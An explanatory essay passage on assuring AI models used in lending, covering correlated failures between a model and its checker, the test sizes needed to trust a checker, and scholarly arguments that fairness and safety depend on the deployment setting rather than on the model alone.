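When 10% of the model's failures also defeat the checker, improving the checker's performance on the rest barely helps. Even if it missed only one in 1,000 of those, the overall failure rate would still be about 1 in 990. If instead the model failed only once in 1,000 cases, and 10% of its failures still defeated the checker, the rate would fall to about 1 in 9,200. When the model and checker share weaknesses, the lender gains much more by improving the model or finding a checker that fails for different reasons.

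Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in a footnote to their 2024 paper that, although systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, the benefit is hard to show or estimate in a particular case. They also expect that systems built around language models will usually need more AI to check them. Two language models trained on much of the same text may well share weaknesses. A person who sees the model's answer before checking it isn't independent either, as the radiologists showed.

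The best evidence would come from testing the checker on a large collection of the model's known failures. If it caught all of 300 independent failures, the lender could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of them. But if the model fails once in 100 cases, the lender would have to test it on about 30,000 cases with known answers to find 300 failures. The lender would therefore have to test the model thoroughly to show that it can safely rely on the checker instead of trusting the model.

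### Are fairness and safety properties of a model at all?

Another objection comes from scholars who study how people use technology. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as courts and workplaces, and not to the technical tools inside them. They describe five traps for researchers who leave out the social setting. Three of them are easy to see in lending:

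- **Framing.** The lender measures fairness up to the model's decision, but loan officers may grant more appeals to men than to women.
- **Portability.** A model that treats groups fairly in one country may not do so in another, where different people work part-time or hold two jobs.
- **Ripple effects.** Officers may take fewer risks once a model scores their decisions, and applicants may move money between accounts to look better.

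The other two traps are reducing a contested idea such as fairness to a formula, and assuming that technology is the right solution. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that the objection applies in practice, because the gaps between groups reversed in live use. Owotogbe and colleagues make a similar point about robustness.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) extend the argument to general-purpose models in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may look like an ordinary business message, and the model that writes it has no information about what the sender will attach. Testing the model more carefully won't solve this, because that information is outside the model. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be elsewhere, for example in software that scans incoming email.

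A test of a model alone can establish that it is unfit for a stated use, though both papers are right that it can't establish that the model will be fair or safe in use. Suppose the invented lender wants the model to decide loans for self-employed people without human help, and requires it to approve at least 90% of those who would repay and at most 20% of those who would default. In a large test, the threshold that approves 90% of repayers also approves 60% of defaulters, and the one that approves 20% of defaulters approves half of the repayers, so no threshold meets both requirements. Better letters, staff training or appeals can't make the model fit to decide these loans alone, though the model might still help an officer who has the applicants' accounts.

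The same reasoning applies to some dangers. If a model cannot carry out a harmful task even with good tools and expert help, that is useful evidence in many settings. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited in this way. Such evidence can become outdated, and it doesn't help with phishing, which requires only ordinary writing.

This reply holds only if someone has stated what the system will be used for and what result counts as a pass. A supplier that describes its product only as "a general-purpose assistant" has made no claim that a test could refute, so each company that deploys the product has to write its own testable claim.
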